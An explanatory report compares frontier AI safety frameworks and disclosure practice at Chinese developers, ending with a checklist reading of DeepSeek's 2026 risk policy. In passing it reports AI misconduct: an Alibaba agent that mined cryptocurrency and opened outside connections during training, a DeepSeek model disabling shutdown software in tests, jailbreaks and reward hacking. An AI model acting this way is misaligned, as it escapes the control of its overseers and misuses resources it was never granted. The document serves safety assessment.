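# Safety frameworks of Chinese AI developers, and how outsiders assess safety practice in foreign labs

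## What a frontier safety framework is and which companies are in question

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the severe harms its models might cause or assist, sets thresholds for them, and commits to particular steps when a model reaches one. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one, under titles like Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI). The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* contains an early outline of the idea, in which developers assess risks as they build more capable systems and set the thresholds and the measures tied to them in advance.

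A safety framework is useful largely because the company decides in advance how much danger is too much. A company that has just spent heavily on a new model, with rivals about to release theirs, is in a poor position to work that out from scratch.

### The parts of a framework

Frameworks differ in length and vocabulary. A complete one has seven working parts:

- The risks it covers. The UK government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gave as examples a model that helps someone acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight. Cyberattacks usually stand beside these.
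- Thresholds, meaning the level of capability or risk at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. A usable threshold is one that a tester could find a model to have crossed.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can give serious help with the harms on the list.
- Safeguards tied to the thresholds, so that a given result leads to a given measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an American non-profit has experts grade AI companies, faults xAI on this point: no procedure connects a crossed threshold to the decision to release, which leaves the thresholds without force.
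- A named decision-maker. The same reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the company's executives.
- Outside review, by people whom the developer does not employ.
- Publication, since nobody outside can hold a company to rules they have never seen.

Suppose a developer's framework lists cyberattacks among its risks and sets the threshold at breaking into ten of twenty simulated company networks without human help. Before launch, testers find that the new model can break into thirteen, which exceeds the threshold. The framework therefore requires the company to keep the model on its own servers, give access only to security firms it has vetted, and monitor what they do with it. The head of safety, whom the framework names as responsible, signs the decision. An outside laboratory repeats the test, and the company publishes the score and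 the measures it took. If the model had broken into only six networks, the company would have released it on its usual terms.

Without a threshold, a company can't tell whether a result of thirteen out of twenty requires action. The framework also has to name a decision-maker, or the head of safety and the head of product can each believe that the other has the last word. Real frameworks are rarely this complete. The Future of Life Institute found that the American ones sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide, and several of the companies that published them have since loosened earlier promises to pause.

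### What companies promised at Seoul

The nearest thing to an international standard for these documents is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of the AI summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom held in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that sixteen companies had agreed to them. They are a safety commitment, meaning a signed public pledge that is usually joint and general, and are not themselves a safety framework. Each signatory pledged to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

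*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs, which cover most of the seven parts. Signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They would also set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Other paragraphs cover internal roles and resources, public reporting, and the role of outsiders.

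The pledge is voluntary and gives companies considerable discretion. Each signatory sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate". It may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public are involved, so it could comply by stating that they are not. A weak framework can therefore meet the Seoul commitments, but a signatory that publishes nothing has not kept the central promise.

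Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The Future of Life Institute later listed DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as non-signatories. DeepSeek did join sixteen other Chinese firms in a domestic pledge in December 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found the pledge's language close to that of the Seoul commitments, with promises to test for severe threats, be open about what models can do, and set up internal safety structures.

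### DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with backing from his quantitative trading fund, High-Flyer, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*. Exovera's company profile, *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), dates the founding to July 2023, in Hangzhou, and lists a partnership, Ningbo Chengen, as the registered investor from that August. The firm became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems and was free to use under a permissive licence. Liu (2026), in *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model*, reported that DeepSeek previewed its successor, V4, in April 2026, again free for anyone to use. DeepSeek describes itself as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence with an open-source approach.

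Z.ai is a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, before the release, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

Alibaba is a technology and e-commerce conglomerate whose shares trade in the United States, and AI is one of its many businesses. Its Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, but it released its current flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without the weights. Smaller open versions were to follow, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*. Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, described how Alibaba removed material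 on offensive cyberattacks from the training data and trained against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A safety framework would also specify the level of capability at which Alibaba must apply these safeguards and who decides whether they are sufficient.

None of the three had a published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence up to 3 June. For Z.ai, this conflicts with the institute's earlier comparison, which listed the company's framework as published and partly in effect. The 2026 statement is later and clearer, and the institute may have previously given Z.ai credit for something short of a framework. If the later statement is right, Z.ai was more than a year past the Seoul deadline. The reviewers also urged Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full framework.

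DeepSeek's position changed in December. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reported on 3 December that the company had just published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. A day later, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) described the policy's three tiers, the highest of which restricts the release of weights.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

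A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its response to an input. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls a model open-weight when those numbers are free to download, use and modify. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) noted that most leading Chinese models are open in this sense and several leading American ones are not. Liu described openness as a way for Chinese firms with less money and fewer advanced chips to win users quickly. Openness also lets outside researchers examine a model on their own machines.

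Developers lose much of their control over a model when they release its weights. When a company runs a model only on its own servers, it can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban a customer, or withdraw the model as soon as someone finds a serious fault. With open weights, it can do these things only on its own website. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it unobserved and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives a precedent from image generation. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, people found that it could produce sexual abuse images of children. The model was eventually withdrawn from official distribution, but copies still circulate.

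It is less clear how much harm this has caused so far. In that December 2025 piece, Transformer judged that DeepSeek's then newest model, V3.2, was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and it knew of few concrete cases of serious misuse. By autumn 2026, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in fourteen countries. Ding and Anderson, who relayed the finding, explained that hackers like open-weight systems because they can run and adjust them locally, but did not say whether these attackers did so.

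Releasing a model's weights changes when a framework has to require evaluations. A developer that hosts its model can tighten the safeguards after seeing how people use it. It can also stage the release, starting with selected users or a hosted service and widening access later. Once the weights are out, the developer can no longer correct a mistake, so it has to run the evaluations before release. Those evaluations have to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals.

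### Policy, practice and behaviour

People who call a company "safe" or "unsafe" may mean its published policy, what its staff do, or how its models behave. The evidence for each comes from a different source.

Anyone can check a published safety policy against a list of parts. Safety practice is what happens inside the company, including which tests the staff run, what they do about bad results, and whether they have ever held back a model because of one. Outsiders learn about practice when the company shows them or when somebody talks. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* cited a person familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek had run internal evaluations of such risks. It added that Chinese companies do not announce the findings. That is one anonymous source, but if the source was right, DeepSeek had at least some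 safety practice more than a year before it had a published policy. A few months later, Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 and could not tell whether the company had skipped them or had run them and kept the results private.

A company can also publish a good framework and not follow it. The Future of Life Institute compared public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI with their companies' commercial behaviour and actions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to what companies do.

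Outsiders can test how a model behaves without the developer's help. The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested a DeepSeek model through its public interface in October 2026. The group found the model safer than earlier versions but still prone to disabling software meant to shut it down. Such results are direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about the company. A model may not help with a weapon because its developer trained it carefully, or because it knows too little chemistry. When a model misbehaves in an outsider's test, its developer may never have looked for the fault, or may have found it and decided to release the model anyway.

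## Finding out what each Chinese developer has published

Chinese developers publish safety material in many places. Test results may appear on a model card (the page that describes a model on a download site such as Hugging Face), in a launch post, in a technical report or in the supplement to a journal article. Policies tend to be on the company's own website, sometimes only in Chinese. For its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM used a journal supplement and a separate web page about models and algorithms to establish the sources of DeepSeek V3's training data. DeepSeek published its December 2026 risk policy in a "transparency centre" on its website, where ITHome noticed it.

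### Sorting the documents

An inventory starts with a list of the company's models, giving each one's release date, its licence and whether its weights are public. The assessor then looks for documents on each model and on the company as a whole, in Chinese and in English, and sorts them into five kinds:

- Joint pledges, which several companies sign and which bind them all in the same words.
- Frameworks, in which one company sets rules for its own models, including those it has not built yet.
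- Model-specific safety results, which name a model and report what a test found. A statement that the company "rigorously tested" its model does not qualify.
- Safety research, meaning papers and investment in methods that might make models safer in general.
- Release restrictions, which limit who gets a model, when they get it, or what it can do. Removing hacking material from the training data belongs here, because it weakens the model that people eventually download.

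One announcement can contain several of these, which the assessor has to separate. It can also include material that looks like safety disclosure but is about something else. In August 2026 Z.ai opened a website listing security flaws that its GLM models had found in other people's software, such as the Linux kernel. The company counted more than 2,400. The list is evidence that the models are good at finding weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether they refuse to help a criminal exploit them.

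The date of each document matters as much as its type. If a company publishes a test result a month after releasing the weights, people who download the model during that month can't see the result first.

Tests by outsiders go on a separate list. Fangcun AI, the Beijing group that tested a DeepSeek model in October 2026, received no money, free computing or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times, so its findings are not a disclosure by DeepSeek. State-run tests can be harder to use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has tested Chinese models against attacks every quarter. *Abandoned?*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, noted that CAICT does not publicly attribute scores to particular companies, so readers can learn that some models failed but not which ones.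 This may be changing. CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 assessments and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

### The joint pledges and whether anyone kept them

The main domestic pledge is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024. CAICT announced it through an industry alliance, and seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu, now Z.ai, evidently signed too, since Singer counted sixteen of the seventeen as new to this kind of pledge, and Zhipu was the only Chinese firm that had already made the Seoul pledge.

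Singer found that the Chinese pledge has fuller requirements on data security and critical infrastructure than the Seoul commitments, and that it includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul text lacks. The pledge puts less weight on thresholds, so a company could keep much of it without ever writing one down. However, a ministry's think tank backs the pledge, and Singer pointed out that earlier recommendations from the same alliance contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

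A second round followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The sponsor this time was the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the new text repeated the 2024 commitments and put slightly more weight on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign it. Little can be concluded from this, since its signature on the 2024 pledge still stands and no public explanation for its absence is known.

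It is hard to tell whether the signatories have kept the domestic pledge. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them in search of dangerous behaviour, but a company can do this without telling anyone. They also promised to be open about what their models can do, which is easier to check because outsiders should be able to find what a company has disclosed. The count of releases below suggests that their record on this second promise is poor.

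The Seoul commitments are easier to judge, because their deadline for publishing a framework passed in February 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers called global compliance patchy and found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), with evidence up to 8 November 2025, is consistent with this. It found that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no publicly available framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Z.ai had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk. The institute found no change in its 2026 edition.

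### A framework from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute rather than one of these companies, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China. The framework sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing severe risks. The two organisations also published an analysis, based on the framework, of the frontier risks of various Chinese and foreign models.

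AI Frontiers considered this a significant step for China, where evaluators had previously paid limited attention to risks such as strategic deception by models and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lab ran its tests with Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked that both the risks and the methods closely resembled those in American and British research.

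Shanghai AI Lab's framework does not bind Alibaba or Z.ai, so an assessor who finds it while searching for "Chinese safety frameworks" should record it only under the lab's entry. Either company could adapt it if it wanted a framework of its own.

The same caution applies to safety research. The number of Chinese safety papers in Concordia's database rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. This is a real change in the country's research community, but it doesn't show what a particular developer, such as Alibaba, does before it releases a model.

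### Z.ai and the two-week delay

Z.ai has gone further than most Chinese developers in restricting a release. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company then published the weights as planned. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

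This was a genuine staged release, and it gave defenders a head start. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay when testing began. Under a safety framework, a developer would keep the weights private until the model met a stated condition. Z.ai named no result that would have led it to extend the delay or cancel the release, and it acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with the weights afterwards.

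Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) is hard to classify. Z.ai reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the leading American models in its table. On ExploitGym, which requires models to turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. Axios reported that the company had trained the model specifically on cyber tasks, so it must have expected some improvement.

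These figures describe a dangerous capability in a named model, so read literally, they are a model-specific safety result. But Z.ai lists them among the model's achievements, next to its coding scores. The card has no figures for how often the model refuses harmful requests or how easily a user can talk it out of refusing. The card's recommended citation is a technical report on GLM-5, an earlier model. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has a published safety result, so an inventory should record what the figures measure as well as that they exist.

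A model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers use many companies' models, before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, and released the weights. Until then, outsiders could not match the model to a developer's safety documents because they did not know for certain who had made it.

Z.ai's main entry under safety research is an investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described it as a billion-dollar bet and ranked it with the staged release among the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer. The entry should describe the investment as a commitment of money until there are findings to record.

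### Alibaba

All of Alibaba's safeguards for Qwen4-Max, including its decision to withhold the weights, count as release restrictions. Ding and Anderson presented that decision as part of a wider retreat by Chinese developers from offensive cyber capabilities. They may be right, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model's weights private, because it sells access to its models through its own cloud. Without a published policy, outsiders can't tell which reason led to the decision, or whether Alibaba would withhold the weights of its next flagship model too.

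Alibaba's researchers have also disclosed an unflattering incident involving one of their own systems. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on an experimental agent called ROME, reports that during training the agent opened a connection to an outside server and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The team learned of this from security alerts. The disclosure is more informative than a general assurance because it names the system and describes what went wrong. However, it covers one accident during training rather than a planned test, and it came with no rule about what Alibaba will do if a commercial model behaves the same way.

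### DeepSeek

Until December 2026, most of what DeepSeek had published about its safety work was general. Its page about models and training stated that the company runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and is developing internal risk-management systems. The company also admitted there that its models produce false information and that it cannot guarantee otherwise. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic account of the SemiAnalysis count, used this page to distinguish describing a policy from publishing a result that readers can match to a particular release.

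DeepSeek has published at least one such result. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure from DeepSeek's technical papers showing that users could jailbreak its model, meaning trick it into answering requests it should refuse, up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that it had dealt with the problem through a separate "risk control system". That system appears to run on DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who downloads the weights would get the model without it, and the higher jailbreak rate would apply to them.

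The company has also described how it reduces reward hacking by agents, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, one of the better English guides to such documents, covered the work in October 2026. The December 2026 policy summary, with its three release tiers, differs from all of these documents because it sets rules for future models.

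### Moonshot, Tencent and ByteDance

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 with limits on its ability to attack computer systems. The company removed cyber-related data from the text the model learned from and the practice environments used later in training, while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions.

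Assessors hope to find evidence like this, with a named model, a number, and a comparison that isolates the safeguard. The safeguard was modest, however, since the restricted model still beat its predecessor, and nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such data was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no existing method could eliminate the risk completely.

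Moonshot also said that, as a principle, it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This comes closest to a threshold among the statements these companies made about individual models in 2026. But the threshold moves, because whenever a rival releases a stronger model, the frontier advances and the principle allows Moonshot to release something more dangerous than before. The principle does not cover biological weapons, and it does not specify which tests determine whether a model would extend the frontier or who at Moonshot decides.

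Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and restricted its cybersecurity training to defensive work. Sunil and Baptista reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company's own specialists had found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Tencent also concluded that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. According to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, it reasoned that Hy4 knows a good deal of biology but is worse at designing open-ended experiments than some of the most advanced models. Tencent gave its conclusions at launch and said that a report on the testing would accompany the weights. The conclusions are difficult to check without the tests, so the inventory should list the report as promised until somebody has read it.

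Tencent also disclosed in October that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. Researchers said agents linked to its cloud service had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised tighter controls on its agents' internet access.

There is very little to record for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Concordia AI noted in October 2026 that the company had set up a new safety department. That is an organisational change rather than one of the five kinds of document, though it may matter a great deal inside the company.

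The table compares the six companies as of early December 2026. It leaves out safety research because large technology companies publish papers on many subjects, and listing those papers would reveal little about release decisions. A dash means that nothing was found. Coverage is thinnest for ByteDance.

| Company | Joint pledges | Framework | Findings on a named model | Release restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
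| Z.ai | Seoul 2024; domestic pledge 2024 | None as of June 2026 | Cyber benchmark scores for GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 weights delayed two weeks, with early access for security partners |
| Alibaba | Domestic pledge 2024 | None as of June 2026 | Training incident with the ROME agent | Qwen4-Max weights withheld; hacking material removed |
| DeepSeek | Domestic pledge 2024, but not its 2025 successor | Policy summary, December 2026 | Jailbreak rates in technical papers | Three release tiers, December 2026 |
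| Moonshot | – | – | Internal cyber score for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber data removed |
| Tencent | Domestic pledge 2024 | – | Cyber and biology conclusions for Hy4 | Offensive cyber data removed |
| ByteDance | – | – | – | – |

DeepSeek's policy summary is the only document from these six companies that could amount to a framework. The restrictions at Z.ai, Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent are safeguards for particular models. None of these four companies has published a rule for when it must apply the same safeguard again.

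The entries for Z.ai and Alibaba are less current than the rest of the table. The last assessment that specifically covered their frameworks used evidence from June 2026, and later news coverage of GLM-5.3 and Qwen4-Max mentions no framework. Journalists would probably have reported a new one, but news coverage doesn't replace a search of the companies' websites, so both sites are worth checking again before relying on the table.

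### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

An inventory of six companies can't show how common disclosure is across the industry. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, tried to measure this in October 2026. It examined releases by nine Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) from 2021 to 15 September 2026. The Reuters report carried by The Indian Express gives the main results:

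| | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 857 | 100% |
| Safety result matched to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

So in 22 of the 31 cases, the result was not available at launch. For a model with open weights, a result that comes after launch is too late to help anyone decide whether releasing it is wise.

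Much of the result depends on the counting rules. According to Arab 48, SemiAnalysis collected 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, and recorded each model's release date, licence and weight status. It then reviewed model cards, release notes and technical reports, counting only documents that gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety, and it did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

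Reuters found 31 releases with a result and 813 with no disclosure, but did not explain the remaining 13 of the 857. These probably had some safety material that did not count as a specific result, such as a general claim about safety training or a finding about a model family that the analysts couldn't tie to one model, though this is a guess from the rules. Counting all 13 as disclosures would only raise the share from 3.6% to 5.1%.

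Whether variants are listed separately makes more difference. Developers often release a model in several sizes, along with faster or specialised versions. Moonshot, for instance, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro together with K3.1 Pro Highspeed. If both had fallen within the period and SemiAnalysis had listed them separately, the published cyber score would have covered only one of them.

There is a good argument for this strictness. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but later training alone raised its score on ExploitBench, another test of developing attacks, from 24.4 to 54.4. A safety result for GLM-5.2 would have been a poor guide to GLM-5.3. A smaller model may also refuse less reliably than the large one it derives from. But the argument is weaker for the dangerous capabilities of smaller versions. If testers find that the largest model in a family can't help with a biological weapon,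 a version a twentieth of the size is unlikely to do better, so counting it as another undisclosed release exaggerates the gap in disclosure.

Variants also distort comparisons between firms. If a company publishes a thorough safety report on its flagship but nothing on the nine smaller versions it releases the same day, its disclosure rate is 10%. A company that releases a single model with one toxicity score gets 100%, although it has disclosed far less. SemiAnalysis calculated rates for individual firms but warned against using them to rank firms on safety, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

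The overall rate is low even with these allowances. If two thirds of the 857 releases were minor variants, and all 31 results were for main models, the share would still be only about 11%. The long period lowers the figure somewhat, since it includes models from 2021 and 2022, when safety reporting in the industry was much less developed. A figure for flagship models released in the past year would be more useful.

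SemiAnalysis also found that, in almost six years, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, meaning a model's escape from human oversight. This finding does not depend on the denominator, and a single counterexample would have refuted it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 came out after the count ended. Moonshot's cyber score and Tencent's conclusions were available at launch and would probably have qualified as results under the counting rules. Tencent covered cyber and biological risks, but the reports on Hy4 mention no test for loss of control.

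The study measured only public disclosure. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*, stated that the study did not establish whether companies had tested their models internally. SemiAnalysis itself limited its negative findings to the material it had examined.

It also gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major launches, so they would very likely do better on flagship models. But they also release smaller versions, which would lower their rates too under the same rules. Until someone applies the method to both countries, the 3.6% is evidence that Chinese developers rarely publish model-specific results, but not of how far they are behind the Americans.

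## Reading DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 against a checklist

The title of DeepSeek's policy translates as "Summary of the DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy". An assessor should begin with the text on the company's website, because press accounts differ on which models each check applies to. Phoenix, a Chinese news site, mentions a "red-line analysis" only for the most capable models, while ITHome lists it for the middle tier too. This analysis checks how near a model comes to a level of risk the company won't accept. ITHome also places testing without safety filters in the middle tier, but Yicai, a business news outlet in Shanghai, reports that every model DeepSeek plans to release openly must undergo it. Yicai's version is more likely, since the reason for the test applies to any open model.

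The published text is called a summary, and DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework, according to TMTPost, another Chinese news site. The company therefore presumably works from a longer document, which may contain numbers and procedures that outsiders can't see.

### Four risks and three tiers

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

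According to Yicai, DeepSeek believes these risks depend on a model's capabilities, how it tends to behave, what resources it can use, and where it is deployed. DeepSeek therefore evaluates capability and propensity separately, according to Phoenix, and also tests whether safeguards work. Evaluators might test capability by instructing a model to deceive someone and seeing how well it does. They might test propensity by giving it an ordinary task in which deception would help and seeing whether it deceives anyone unprompted.

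DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with the strongest existing ones. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* is the clearest account of the approvals. Combined with ITHome's list of requirements, it gives the following picture:

| Tier | Capability in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment, after which DeepSeek may offer the model as a service and release its weights |
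| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models available through controlled channels | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval. To release the weights, DeepSeek also needs its ethics committee's approval and must consider a staged release |
| L3 | Level with or above those leading models | Red-line analysis. DeepSeek may release the weights only if the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which it must record internally, and the ethics committee approves |

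The tiers apply to each risk area separately, so one model can be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology. A dangerous result in one area therefore stays visible even if the result in another is harmless, whereas an average score would hide it.

DeepSeek also assesses the open release of a model's weights separately from its hosted service, which people reach through DeepSeek's website or its API (the interface that lets other companies' software use the model). A model could therefore pass for the hosted service and fail for open release. This is probably the most important practical change for a company that has built its reputation on free downloads.

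### How a red-line analysis works

None of the press accounts gives DeepSeek's actual red lines, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose the company drew its red line for cyberattacks at a model that lets an untrained person break into a hospital's internal network. Evaluators would first measure how far such a person gets with the new model. DeepSeek would then apply safeguards, such as removing hacking material from the training data, and measure again. The danger that remains is the residual risk.

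If the untrained person now gets no further than defacing the hospital's public website, the residual risk is well below the red line. If they get past most of the internal defences before failing, the risk is still below the line, but the margin is thin. An open release needs a wide margin because testers work for a few weeks, while the people who download a model have years to find better instructions for it and connect it to better tools.

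When DeepSeek finds the residual risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix. Yicai Global reports simply that DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release.

DeepSeek tests models intended for open release with its hosted service's filters turned off. Those filters can block a dangerous request before it reaches the model, but they aren't included with the weights. A test with the filters on would measure the safety of DeepSeek's website and show very little about the risk that a downloaded copy poses to other people.

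However, if evaluators switch off the filters but leave the model's trained refusals in place, the model may decline to help with a weapon and receive a reassuring score, even though Transformer called such protections trivial to remove. A realistic test would therefore include a version that the evaluators had retrained to comply with every request. The press accounts describe only removing the service's filters, so an assessor should check whether the policy mentions retraining.

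### Seven questions for any framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them, from developers that include Microsoft, Amazon, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. No Chinese company is among the twelve. A reader can put the same questions to any of these documents:

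1. Are the thresholds measurable? Look for named tests and for scores or outcomes that count as crossing the line.
2. Who decides? Look for a post or a committee, and for how its members get there.
3. Who can stop a release, and can anyone overrule them?
4. Does the policy cover internal use, meaning models that the company's own staff and systems already run before any release?
5. Does anyone outside the company review the evaluations?
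6. Will the company publish the results, and will it do so before launch?
7. Can the company change the policy silently? Look for version numbers, dates and a record of changes.

DeepSeek's tiers are measurable in principle, since anyone can run the same test on two models and compare the scores. But the press accounts leave out important details, such as which tests DeepSeek uses and what it does when a model leads on one cyber test and trails on another. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI instead defined its "High" cyber threshold by what a model can do, for instance automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. That threshold doesn't change when a rival improves, but people can disagree about what counts as well defended. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers were still urging OpenAI to make its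 thresholds measurable.

The red lines are harder to measure than the tiers. If DeepSeek has defined the red lines only in general terms, two evaluators with the same test results could disagree about whether a margin is sufficient.

A new AI Technology Ethics Committee makes the decisions. It both implements the policy and oversees it, so it supervises its own work. It must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee therefore includes people who understand the model, but some of them will have spent months preparing the launch they are asked to judge.

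The committee can stop an open release at L2 or L3 by withholding its approval. At OpenAI, the leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want removed. DeepSeek's committee appears to have more formal power, but the press accounts don't make clear whether the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, could overrule it or replace its members. Even if he couldn't, a committee of employees may find it difficult to refuse him.

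Internal use appears to be the largest gap. DeepSeek presents the policy as covering a model's whole life cycle, but the two channels it assesses both involve releasing the model outside the company. A model can do damage before release. Alibaba's ROME agent, for example, mined cryptocurrency during training. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers faulted OpenAI on internal use too, because it evaluated the risks only after staff had begun to use a model widely.

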